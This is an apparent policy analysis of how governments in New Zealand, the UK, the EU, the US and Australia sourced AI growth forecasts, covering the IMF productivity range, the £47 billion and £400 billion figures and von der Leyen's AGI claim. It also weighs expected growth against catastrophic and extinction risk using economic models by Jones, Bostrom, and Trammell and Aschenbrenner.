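The strategy treats risk mainly as something that discourages businesses from adopting AI. MBIE listed "perceived complexity, ethics, and risk" among the barriers to adoption, and responded with guidance on issues such as privacy, cybersecurity and intellectual property. It also said that media coverage of "dystopian scenarios", misuse and job losses added to companies' doubts about whether AI would pay. MBIE did not dispute the scenarios, but hoped the strategy would raise awareness and encourage businesses to experiment.

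Four of the eight entries in MBIE's reference list come from Datacom, Google, Microsoft and Spark, which all sell technology. The other four are a comparison of national AI strategies, an Australian survey of adoption, a report on regulation for the US Congress and a survey of workers. None is a study of severe risk. MBIE concluded that the cost of inaction might exceed the investment that AI requires. Like Clifford's "asymmetric bet", this comparison leaves out harm from the technology itself.

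MBIE discussed some risks in their own right, including training models on Māori cultural knowledge without consent. It promised to update laws when new risks arose and to support international work that improves global security. Critics still found the strategy "worryingly light" on ethics, according to RNZ's *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025).

All three governments also defended safety measures as a way to increase adoption. The Indian committee wrote that innovation and adoption would stagnate without trust. Australia's government wrote that the country could not seize the economic opportunities of AI if people did not trust it, and New Zealand's government wanted companies to "invest with confidence". The argument works for harms that people can see, since customers who lose money to a chatbot's bad advice will stop using it. But it works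 badly for rare and severe harms, because people may trust a system for years before it does something catastrophic. During those years, a government that watches only trust and adoption would see nothing wrong.

### Von der Leyen's forecast and its sources

Forecasts of very capable AI played a small part in these three strategies, but the president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, used one directly. On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, argued that the EU needed a more flexible budget. Officials had designed the current budget in 2019 and 2020 and had committed 90% of it in advance. AI was her first example of how quickly the world had changed since then. During the budget negotiations, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this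 to happen already next year."

She gave no source for the forecast. She concluded from it that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period, and that the EU must therefore be able to move money quickly. Later in the speech she proposed a European Competitiveness Fund to invest in AI and other strategic industries. The forecast therefore supported flexible spending directly and investment in AI only indirectly.

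In her budget speech, von der Leyen did not mention any danger from AI that could reason almost as well as a person. A budget speech is not the obvious place to do so, and the EU already had the AI Act. But the Commission's priorities were shifting. In the same month, Csernatoni (2025) described a "recent deregulatory shift" in the EU's AI policy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

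The Commission also used such forecasts in its AI Continent Action Plan, where it expected the next frontier models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) quoted this line as an example of speculation in policy. The Commission presented AGI there as an advance to look forward to, while the Australian government listed the same prospect as a threat.

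The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission in a freedom of information request what von der Leyen's statement was based on. Combs (2025) reported in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually named its sources as statements by three chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use. RTÉ reported that the council also complained to the European Ombudsman that at least one link in a Commission reply to a request for documents had come from ChatGPT.

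On 10 November the council published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the claim, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later, more than 200 people had signed it. The signatories called the executives' words "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", as quoted in the blogger peberanek's *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). They also asked von der Leyen to seek impartial scientific evidence.

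A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The Commission meant only that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested", and that plans should not depend on forecasts made five or ten years earlier. "Approach human reasoning" is vague enough to allow this reading, but von der Leyen had given a date and said "we expect", which is a stronger claim than the one the spokesperson defended. The weaker claim would have been enough for her argument, since a budget needs to be flexible whenever forecasts change a lot, even if the latest one is wrong.

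The scientists were right about the Commission's sourcing. All three executives gain when governments believe that AI is about to become much more capable, and the Commission named no independent source it had used to check their statements. But as with the companies Vance accused, a selfish motive doesn't make them wrong, and Amodei and Altman see their companies' models before the public does. The Commission could have compared their statements with a survey of researchers, such as the one the Indian committee cited, or with the International AI Safety Report.

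Later events have made the forecast look much less like hype. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models over national security concerns. One of them, Mythos, can search large amounts of code on its own for unknown security flaws and combine the ones it finds, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*. This progress shows that the executives' statements were more reliable than the scientists had thought, but not that the Commission had good evidence in May 2025.

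Von der Leyen responded to the Anthropic case at a G7 meeting, with Amodei among the company leaders present. She said that Europe and the United States shared an interest in ensuring that people and companies could "safely use the best AI models". In a post after the meeting, she called AI's development exponential and warned of risks to free, democratic societies, according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. She had cited the speed of AI's progress a year earlier to argue for a more flexible budget, and now also cited it to argue for cooperation on safety.

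## Where the productivity figures came from and how they were quoted

The British government had a better source for its main growth figure than von der Leyen had for her forecast. On the day it published Clifford's plan, it announced that AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year, worth an average of £47 billion a year. The productivity figure came from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which had given a range, and the government quoted only the top of it.

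### From the IMF's range to £47 billion

In its April 2024 World Economic Outlook, the IMF estimated that AI would raise productivity in Britain by 0.9% to 1.5% a year. Its estimate for the world was 0.1% to 0.8% a year over a decade. Both ranges come from a short box by Marina Tavares, an IMF economist.

Tavares used a model in which AI takes over some tasks from workers, makes other workers better at their jobs, and raises productivity generally, which encourages investment. She fitted the model to Britain because many British jobs are exposed to AI and because there are data on what British households own. In the more cautious of her two scenarios, AI mostly helps workers whose skills complement it, and British output ends up almost 10% higher. In the optimistic one, AI also raises productivity across the economy, and output ends up 16% higher. Most of the gain arrives in the first decade.

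A gain of almost 10% over ten years is about 0.9% a year, and a gain of 16% is about 1.5% a year. The two ends of the British range therefore seem to come from Tavares's two scenarios, which differ in their assumptions about the technology.

In its press release *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), the UK government wrote that Britain could gain the 1.5 points "if AI is fully embraced", which implied that the country could reach the top of the range through greater effort. Adoption matters, but it does not account for the difference between the two scenarios. Tavares attributed Britain's good prospects to existing strengths, including its regulatory framework. The government wrote in the same press release that "blockers" had held the AI industry back for too long.

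The government also promised more money in working people's pockets. Tavares found that all workers' incomes would rise, but the press release left out that they would rise by 2% for low earners and almost 14% for high earners, increasing inequality.

The government gave no source or method for the £47 billion, although The Digital Insider's *UK Government signs off sweeping AI action plan* attributed it to the Treasury, the British finance ministry. The figure can be reconstructed as 1.5% of £3.1 trillion. Britain's annual output was a little under £3 trillion in 2024 and would average roughly £3.1 trillion over the next decade. On this reading, £47 billion is the extra growth from a single year.

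But growth accumulates, so if AI adds £47 billion to annual output in the first year and the same again in the second, output is £94 billion higher in the second year. By the tenth year it is £470 billion higher, and the average over the decade is about £260 billion. The government had chosen the most optimistic growth rate available but, if the reconstruction is right, reported less than a fifth of the average annual gain that rate implies. On the four-grade scale, the 1.5 points count as a figure with a cited source and the £47 billion as a figure without one.

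Others repeated both numbers with further changes. The trade publication Intelligent Data Centres' *UK Government unveils £47bn AI investment plan* presented the expected benefit as money the government would spend. The Tony Blair Institute's *The economic case for reimagining the state* also quoted only the IMF's top figure, though it added that the timing of the gains was highly uncertain. In June 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked what assessment the government had made of AI's effect on growth. Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, replied in July in HM Treasury's *Business* (2025). He repeated the IMF's top figure, on condition that the country embraced AI "fully and safely". By adding "safely", he conceded that the gain depends on avoiding harm, but he did not say how much of it Britain would lose if AI turned out to be unsafe.

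### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

The 1.5% figure also depends on the definition of productivity. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and it rises only when an economy gets more out of the workers and equipment it has. If a bakery buys a second oven and its two bakers produce more bread, labour productivity rises, but total factor productivity may not change, because the extra bread came from the extra oven.

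In Tavares's optimistic scenario, output rises by 16% but total factor productivity by only almost 4%, or about 0.4% a year. Most of the remaining gain comes from capital deepening, where companies invest in more equipment per worker. The extra output is real, but money spent on data centres is not available for other things. The 1.5% is therefore growth in output, and efficiency improves by roughly a quarter as much.

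The distinction explains an apparent contradiction between two IMF publications. Bellon, Deb and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, cited a newer estimate that AI would add 0.1% to 0.5% a year to Britain's total factor productivity. That range includes the 0.4% from Tavares's optimistic scenario, so the lower figures do not mean that the IMF had cut its 1.5% forecast by two-thirds.

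### How economists make these estimates

Most estimates of AI's effect on total factor productivity start from tasks. Economists divide each job into tasks, estimate how many of them AI could help with, and multiply:

*Gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of tasks exposed to AI × average saving per task × share of those tasks for which companies adopt AI*

The shares are weighted by total spending on each task, so a saving in accountancy counts for more than the same saving in a tiny profession. The multiplication is an approximation that works best for small changes.

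Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate of US productivity gains from AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took about 20% of tasks to be exposed to AI and assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs by an average of 27% on such tasks. Since labour is only part of the cost of a task, he reduced the saving to 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade. He then lowered this to about 0.53% because he expected AI to help less with hard tasks than with the easy ones researchers had tested.

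Bellon and colleagues reported much wider ranges from the research. AI might affect 23% to 80% of tasks and might raise productivity on each by 15% to 55%. The table shows the formula's results for these inputs. The adoption rates in the last three rows are illustrative.

| Inputs | Tasks exposed | Saving per task | Adoption | Gain over a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 14.4% | 23% | 0.66% |
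| Low inputs, half adopted | 23% | 15% | 50% | 1.7% |
| High inputs, half adopted | 80% | 55% | 50% | 22% |
| High inputs, mostly adopted | 80% | 55% | 80% | 35% |

These results cover nearly the whole range that Bellon and colleagues found in published estimates, from below 1% to 35% over a decade. Modest disagreements about each of the three inputs multiply into a fiftyfold difference in the result.

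All three inputs are open to dispute. Exposure is a matter of judgement, and some researchers now leave that judgement to a language model. The savings come largely from experiments on well-defined work, and the results may not hold across a whole economy. In two studies that several of these estimates draw on, programmers became about 55% more productive with AI, and customer support agents resolved cases about 14% faster. Global Government Forum's *Measuring up*, a review of studies of AI in the public sector, criticised research that asks people how much time AI has saved them without letting them answer that a task took longer. It also found that such studies rarely count the lifetime cost of the technology.

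There are good reasons to think the low estimates are too low. Acemoglu relied on experiments with the models of 2022 and 2023, and AI can now do many tasks that those models could not. The formula also describes a one-off improvement in existing work. Bellon and colleagues pointed out that AI could speed up innovation by automating part of the work of producing new ideas and technologies, so current estimates could be conservative.

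### Later estimates for Britain

In November 2025, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the official forecasts for the British budget, published its own view alongside a briefing paper, *Forecasting productivity* (2025). The OBR put AI's contribution to productivity growth at 0.2 percentage points by 2030, according to a summary by Resultsense (2025). Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported that the contribution could reach 0.8 points within ten years, but the OBR considered the effect highly uncertain and expected most of it in the second half of the decade. The OBR's highest figure was about half the one in the January press release, and its figure for 2030 was less than a seventh of it.

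The Treasury knew about the uncertainty. Two weeks after Livermore quoted the 1.5 points, another minister, Emma Reynolds, was asked whether the department had modelled AI's effect on the public finances. In HM Treasury's *Economic Situation* (2025), she mentioned no such model, referred the questioner to the OBR, and wrote that the size and timing of any boost to productivity remained "highly uncertain". Both ministers' answers were defensible, but the government used only Livermore's in its publicity.

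The UK government was just as cautious when it planned its spending. It had published an estimate that digital technology could save the public sector £45 billion a year, and a member of Parliament asked why the 2025 Spending Review did not include it. In HM Treasury's *Public Sector* (2025), the minister Darren Jones described the figure as a long-term estimate of potential benefits.

The UK government later turned to the OECD's estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, and this time quoted both ends of the range, in its *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market*. A minister also cited OECD analysis in March 2026, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence*. Boston Consulting Group's *The UK’s £1 trillion AI opportunity methodology* gave a lower range of 0.3 to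 0.8 points, partly because it used different measures of exposure and a wider set of studies on savings.

| Estimate | Measure | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, for the United States | Total factor productivity | About 0.07% |
| Bellon and colleagues, citing newer research | Total factor productivity | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| IMF, optimistic scenario of 2024 | Total factor productivity | About 0.4% |
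| BCG | Labour productivity | 0.3 to 0.8 points |
| OECD | Labour productivity | 0.4 to 1.2 points |
| OBR | Productivity growth | 0.2 points by 2030, up to 0.8 within ten years |
| IMF range of 2024 | Output, described as productivity | 0.9% to 1.5% |

In most of these forecasts, AI noticeably raises British growth. Even half a percentage point a year would be valuable to an economy whose productivity has hardly grown since the 2008 financial crisis, so the government did not need the highest figure to argue for adopting AI. The Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology have since set up an AI Economics Institute to gather more evidence on AI's economic effects, which suggests they did not think the existing evidence was good enough.

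### The £400 billion in Clifford's plan

Clifford used a figure of £400 billion by 2030 instead of the IMF's estimate. It came from Public First's *Google’s Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), which Google commissioned. Public First stated that Google had supplied no additional data and did not endorse the estimates, but Google used the same publication to recommend policies, including a check on how every new rule affects innovation.

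Public First used a version of the task-based method. It took 17,000 work tasks from an American database of about 800 occupations and used a language model to estimate how likely AI was to cut the time for each task by at least half. It weighted the tasks by their importance to each occupation, combined the occupations according to employment and wages, and converted the results to British jobs. It assumed that the full effect would take 10 to 20 years, as the effects of earlier technologies had.

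That last assumption is hard to reconcile with a figure for 2030, only seven years after the study. Some of the benefit would arrive before the full effect, but the published method omits how much, so readers cannot reproduce the £400 billion. It is also unclear whether the figure is extra output in 2030 alone or the total for all the years to 2030. The first would equal about 14% of the British economy, or nearly 2% a year from 2023, which is faster than the IMF's optimistic scenario. The second would mean a much smaller annual effect. Public First described the figure as equivalent to an annual growth rate of 2.6%, which fits the first reading better. BCG also arrived at £400 billion, but as the cumulative gain over a decade in its lowest scenario.

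The study did not count the harm to some jobs and businesses, according to HRreview's *AI to boost UK economy by £400bn says Google report*. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, had included job losses in an earlier estimate. *Government’s AI Action Plan is a first step* (2025), which IPPR published on the day of Clifford's plan, repeated its finding that AI could bring Britain gains of up to £306 billion a year with no job losses, or eight million job losses with no gain in GDP. Ministers who see that the gain could be zero have a reason to ask which outcome their policies encourage, while a single figure of £400 billion leaves them to ask only how to reach it sooner.

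ICAEW's *UK could net £59bn through better tech use* reported a claim that Peter Kyle, who later commissioned Clifford's plan, made while in opposition. Using OBR figures, he said that wider use of existing digital technology would raise national productivity by 0.5%. He said this would increase the government's fiscal headroom, the margin by which it expects to meet its own borrowing rules, from £13 billion to £72 billion by the fifth year. A single 0.5% rise would add only about £15 billion a year to the whole economy, so Kyle presumably meant a 0.5% rise every year. As with the £47 billion, the public could not tell whether the gain was yearly or accumulated.

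### Australia and New Zealand

Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic reform, was more careful about its measures. Its August 2025 interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, said AI would probably raise multifactor productivity (its name for total factor productivity) by more than 2.3% over a decade, and calculated that this would raise labour productivity by about 4.3%. The labour productivity figure is higher because more efficient companies also invest more in equipment.

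Most people heard a third figure, that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years. This is 4.3% of a A$2.7 trillion economy, so it appears to be how much higher annual output would be at the end of the decade. The Commission's growth rate works out at about 0.4% a year, less than a third of the rate in the British press release.

The Commission also warned that badly designed rules could reduce the gains, and recommended that the government pause its work on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI while it looked for gaps in existing law. Four months later the government dropped the guardrails. The estimate supports the narrow point that rules that slow adoption have an economic cost. To justify a pause on that basis, the Commission needed to compare that cost with the harm the guardrails might prevent, and it had no equivalent estimate of that harm.

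In New Zealand's strategy, MBIE wrote that generative AI could add NZ$76 billion to the economy by 2038, between a sixth and a fifth of the country's current annual output. This headline figure came from research that Microsoft published with the consultancy Accenture. Like Clifford, MBIE used an estimate from a company that sells AI. A vendor's study can be sound, and both sources were public, but neither government gave an independent estimate alongside the vendor's.

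### AI investment and American growth

The US Action Plan gave no productivity forecast. White House officials came to rely instead on the share of current economic growth that comes from spending on AI. In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that AI-related investment accounted for half of American GDP growth. He warned that a reversal would risk a recession and said the country must not go backwards.

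Some calculations put the share even higher. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had advised President Barack Obama, found that information-processing equipment and software accounted for only 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. He added that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown faster. The 92% therefore does not measure how much growth the country would have lost without the boom.

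Economists also objected that much of the equipment comes from abroad. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up all spending and subtract imports. If an American company spends $10 billion on servers made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $10 billion, and American GDP doesn't change. Only the American part of the project adds to GDP, such as building the data centre and installing the machines. A calculation that counts the investment but ignores the imports will exaggerate AI's contribution. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said in early 2026 that after this correction AI investment had added almost nothing to American growth in 2025.

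The objection's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't prove the boom was unimportant. Spending on AI also raised share prices, which may have led shareholders to spend more, and American chip designers earned large profits on hardware made elsewhere.

Another limitation of Sacks's figure as a reason for policy is that it measures what companies spend to build AI, not how the AI affects productivity. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it. Sacks also did not show that safety rules would cause the reversal he feared. Testing models for dangerous abilities costs a developer very little compared with its computers, so requiring it might have no measurable effect on investment.

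### Large-scale harm in the growth models

None of these estimates allows for a catastrophe. Every input to the task-based formula is a share or a saving, so the lowest result it can give is zero. A pandemic that began with an AI-designed pathogen, or a cyberattack that shut down a power grid for weeks, would reduce output through deaths and idle factories, which the formula does not include. Economists had estimated what AI would do for output if nothing went badly wrong. They had not examined these harms, so their estimates are not evidence that the harms would be small.

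Public First separately estimated that AI could save British businesses £2 billion to £3 billion a year by detecting and preventing cyberattacks. It noted that criminals also use digital technology to create new kinds of attack, but it did not estimate how much their use of AI would add to the losses from attacks.

Acemoglu went further than most, arguing that AI can increase GDP while reducing welfare when people pay for products that leave them worse off, such as tools for online manipulation. He was warning against using GDP as the measure of success, but his argument concerns everyday harms rather than catastrophic risk.

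Bellon and colleagues modelled a serious disruption in which Britain loses access to foreign AI models. They found that even a moderate loss of access could greatly reduce output, and they recommended investing in British AI as a form of insurance. They treated the danger as a matter of trade and geopolitics. Yet in June 2026, the month they finished the paper, the US government made Anthropic block access to its latest models because of what those models might enable people to do. A dangerous ability can therefore interrupt forecast growth even if nobody uses it to cause harm. Bellon and colleagues also modelled regulation as a constraint on adoption, and found that halving that constraint and training more people in AI skills would together increase the gains by two-thirds. Their simulation includes the gains from lighter rules but not the accidents or attacks that the existing rules might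 have prevented.

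## Whether expected growth can outweigh catastrophic risk

A growth forecast that leaves out catastrophes cannot show whether the growth is worth the risk. Clifford came closest to weighing the two in his "asymmetric bet", but he left out the danger of the technology itself. Economists had already published models that include this danger. In those models, even a small risk of extinction usually outweighs the growth the British government hoped for, unless AI also helps people live much longer.

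### Clifford's asymmetric bet

In the plan that the UK government published, Clifford's argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows what AI will look like in ten years, but experts on balance expect rapid progress to continue.
2. If progress slows, Britain will still benefit greatly from today's AI and from the infrastructure and skills it has paid for.
3. If progress continues, countries with a stake in advanced AI can shape science, technology and work, while the others will see those decisions made abroad.
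4. Therefore the risks of "underinvesting and underpreparing" are much greater than the risks of the opposite, and Britain should make the bet.

The table sets out the outcomes. Clifford's argument covers the first two rows.

| | Britain invests heavily | Britain invests little |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Some wasted money, but useful AI and infrastructure | Britain misses moderate gains |
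| Progress continues | Britain gains income and influence | Other countries make the decisions |
| Progress continues and AI causes a catastrophe | Not considered | Not considered |

The argument is reasonable but incomplete, and Clifford did not estimate the size of any gain or loss. The third row could change the result if British investment made a catastrophe more or less likely. Clifford hoped that successful British companies would give the country influence over AI's safety, which would reduce the danger, but those companies could also add to the competition between developers, which might increase the danger.

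Clifford was mainly advising Britain on computers, skills and adoption, and most of that spending has little effect on whether somebody builds a dangerous model. He could therefore leave out the third row and still conclude that Britain should invest. The argument is no reason to worry less about catastrophic risk, because Britain could make the investments and regulate frontier models too. The same reasoning also supports spending on safety, since precautions would waste a little money if AI turned out to be harmless but could be worth far more than they cost if it turned out to be dangerous.

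### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford University, and a journal published the final version of his paper in December 2024, a month before Clifford's plan. His basic model has three main inputs:

- **The growth rate that AI makes possible.** Jones used 10% a year, compared with the 2% that the United States has averaged over the past 150 years.
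- **The yearly risk that AI kills everyone.** Jones tried 1% and 2%, and described these values as "completely made up".
- **How fast extra consumption loses value.** Economists write this as γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, however rich they are. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has a ceiling that no income can exceed.

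Another year of AI raises consumption but carries a chance of losing all future years of life. To compare the two, Jones needed a price for a year of life. American policymakers value the remaining life of a typical 40-year-old at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 years. That is about six times what an average American consumes in a year. Society should keep using the AI as long as:

*yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth*

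In this model, a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption, so a 1% risk amounts to an expected loss of 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so society should go ahead. But as people grow richer, they have more to lose and gain less from further consumption, so the value of a year of life rises relative to consumption. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

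How soon that happens depends on γ. If γ is 1, society should continue for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. With a yearly risk of 2%, the left side starts at 12%, so society should not use the AI at all for either value of γ.

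In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) considered AI that could replace all human labour and might raise growth towards 20% to 30% a year. They reported that most estimates put γ above 1, in which case they found that society should pay a great deal to prevent extinction and might do better not to develop such AI if the risk could not be eliminated. They warned that economists have little experience applying this kind of formula to the survival of humanity.

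### A gain of 1.5 percentage points a year

The British government said AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year, the top of the IMF's range. Under Jones's rule, dividing that figure by six gives a break-even risk of 0.25% a year, or one in 400. If AI raised the yearly risk of extinction by more than that, the growth would not be worth it.

The rule also covers smaller catastrophes, because Jones treated a 1% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 1% of people. In a country of 69 million, a yearly risk of 0.25% equals about 170,000 expected deaths a year. Many people think extinction is worse than the same expected number of separate deaths, and Jones noted that this view could justify a lower limit.

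Jones also built a fuller model in which society takes the risk once, when it adopts AI, and then grows faster. The table applies his formula to a rise in growth from 2% to 3.5%, keeping his other assumptions. The last column adapts the formula to a gain that lasts only ten years, which is closer to the IMF's forecast that most of the gain arrives in the first decade.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | Highest acceptable one-time risk if the gain is permanent | Highest acceptable one-time risk if it lasts ten years |
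|---|---|---|
| γ just above 1 | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| γ = 2 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| γ = 3 | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Katja Grace and colleagues asked more than 2,500 AI researchers about the existential risk from AI, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Both figures exceed every limit in the table except the one in the top row for a permanent gain.

This comparison probably understates the case for growth. The researchers were thinking of AI far more capable than Britain would need for 1.5% growth. A hospital that uses an existing model to write letters raises productivity without making extinction noticeably more likely. The growth should be compared with the extra risk that a particular policy creates, which no government estimated. But the calculation does show how little extra risk would outweigh the growth. If γ is 2 and the gain lasts ten years, the limit is less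 than one percentage point.

### Medicine and the cost of delay

The case for moving fast is much stronger if AI speeds up medicine, because longer lives and extinction both affect how many years people live. Jones supposed that AI cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With growth of 10% and a γ of 2, the highest acceptable one-time risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Growth contributes little to this result, since the same formula gives a limit of about 26% with the lower death rate and no extra growth.

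The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the argument further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He pointed out that 170,000 people die every day, and compared launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He assumed that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. On those assumptions, launching it would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%.

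The 97% figure compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it, but governments can also wait. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of humanity. Even if superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from the day of its launch, delaying it by a year would save lives on balance if the delay cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points.

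When Bostrom allowed safety to improve with time, his results supported much more caution. The best delay was usually less than ten years, and often zero when the initial risk was low. In many scenarios, the best plan was to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, because researchers would learn most once they had the finished system to study. When he added safety tests to the model, the best policy was to launch soon if the system kept passing and wait if it kept failing. This policy works only if somebody is willing and able to delay the launch when a test fails, and the US Action Plan did not propose giving anyone the power to do so.

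The threshold also depends on a very optimistic assumption about medicine. It would fall from 97% to 33% if superintelligence added 20 years to life instead of 1,360. Bostrom counted only people alive today and left future generations for later work. Including them would strengthen the case for caution, since extinction would prevent all their lives, while a delay would only postpone the benefits. However, Jones found that concern for future generations can also favour speed if those generations would live longer too.

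The official productivity forecasts do not include a fall in death rates. To justify rapid AI development on medical grounds, a government would need a separate forecast of how many lives AI would save and how soon. New treatments must still pass clinical trials, however fast AI discovers them. The government would also need to show that saving those lives depends on the riskiest models, since specialised medical AI might save some of them.

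### Restraint by one country

A country that slows down may give up growth without making the world safer, because a rival such as China could build the same technology anyway. In Jones's rule, the relevant quantity is how much a country's own policy changes the risk. If Britain slowed down and this lowered the world's yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.99%, it would be worth giving up only 0.06% of growth. This argument against slowing down is weaker for the United States, because its companies lead the field and its policies therefore affect the risk more.

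The size of a developer's lead also limits how long it can pause. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader that pauses alone has about 12 months before its closest follower overtakes it. This figure depends on an assumption about how fast the follower catches up, so it is not a forecast, but it illustrates that a leader may be able to spend some time on safety without losing its place.

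If every country applied this argument to its own growth, the total risk could be far higher than any of them would accept. Suppose British policy raised British growth by 1.5 percentage points and the world's yearly risk of extinction by 0.25 points. Under Jones's rule, British people would break even, but the other 99% of humanity would bear the same risk without the growth.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found a similar result for companies. When the market is large enough, companies in their model race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect to end up worse off if they achieve it. A race is therefore poor evidence that racing is worthwhile. They also found that policies such as binding commitments and rules on computing resources can sometimes improve the outcome.

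Some precautions work without an agreement between countries. If DNA suppliers screen their orders, a biological attack becomes harder whether the attacker used an American model or a Chinese one. A government can also protect its own hospitals and power grids against AI-enabled cyberattacks, wherever the model was made. The weakness of unilateral restraint is a reason to prefer such measures to a pause, but not to neglect the risk.

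### Whether growth pays for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argued in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress can make humanity safer in the long run, first because the world spends less time in each dangerous stage. For example, if a stage carries a 0.5% yearly risk of extinction, the total risk is about 39% if the stage lasts 100 years and about 22% if it lasts 50. Stopping progress would leave the world in that stage permanently, and a catastrophe would eventually become almost certain.

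Trammell and Aschenbrenner's other reason is that richer societies will pay more for safety. As people's consumption grows, they lose less by giving up some of it, and they have more to protect. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and then fall, as pollution has in some countries that grew rich. In their December 2025 revision, they concluded that the growth rate that minimises the risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

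This is a good objection to stopping all technological progress, but opportunity-first policy does not speed up all progress equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave an example in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace while the dangerous technology accelerates. In that example, faster progress reduces the chance of survival to zero. AI could follow this pattern if models improved faster than researchers learned to test and control them.

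The benefit of moving faster is also smaller if the danger comes from each new step in technology instead of from time spent at a given level. If training each more powerful model carries a fixed risk, training it sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. Slowing down would not reduce that risk either, unless developers used the extra time to make the next model safer.

Growth also improves safety only if someone spends some of the added wealth on it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly assumed a government that tightens its precautions as the country gets richer and the technology more dangerous. Their argument depends on that policy, so it doesn't justify weaker precautions.

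### The price of making AI safer

Jones originally framed the decision about AI as a choice between using it and stopping. Most real safety measures fall between the two, and some may even help growth. Bellon and colleagues listed uncertainty about regulation among the obstacles to AI adoption in Britain. They recommended that the government give more priority to clarifying its rules, since businesses are more willing to invest when they know what the law requires. They also found gains from reducing regulatory constraints, so some rules do slow growth, but the effect depends on the rule. For example, a requirement to test the few most powerful models would hardly affect a shop that uses AI to manage its stock.

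In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that companies would build AI anyway and asked how much society should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. In his main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Safety spending could remove up to half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best choice was to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the decade, even without counting future generations.

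Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In another third it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. He had to guess how well safety spending works, so the exact percentages mean little. But to justify spending almost nothing, a government would need evidence that the risk was tiny or that safety research was ineffective, and neither the British nor the American plan contained such evidence.

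A delay may also be less of a setback than it seems, because developers' computing power grows so quickly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer whose computing power quadruples every year and who normally uses half of it to make models more capable. If the developer spends the first year on safety instead, it can then follow its original research programme a year late, using only an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Every new model arrives a year later, but the developer has much more capacity left for safety research.

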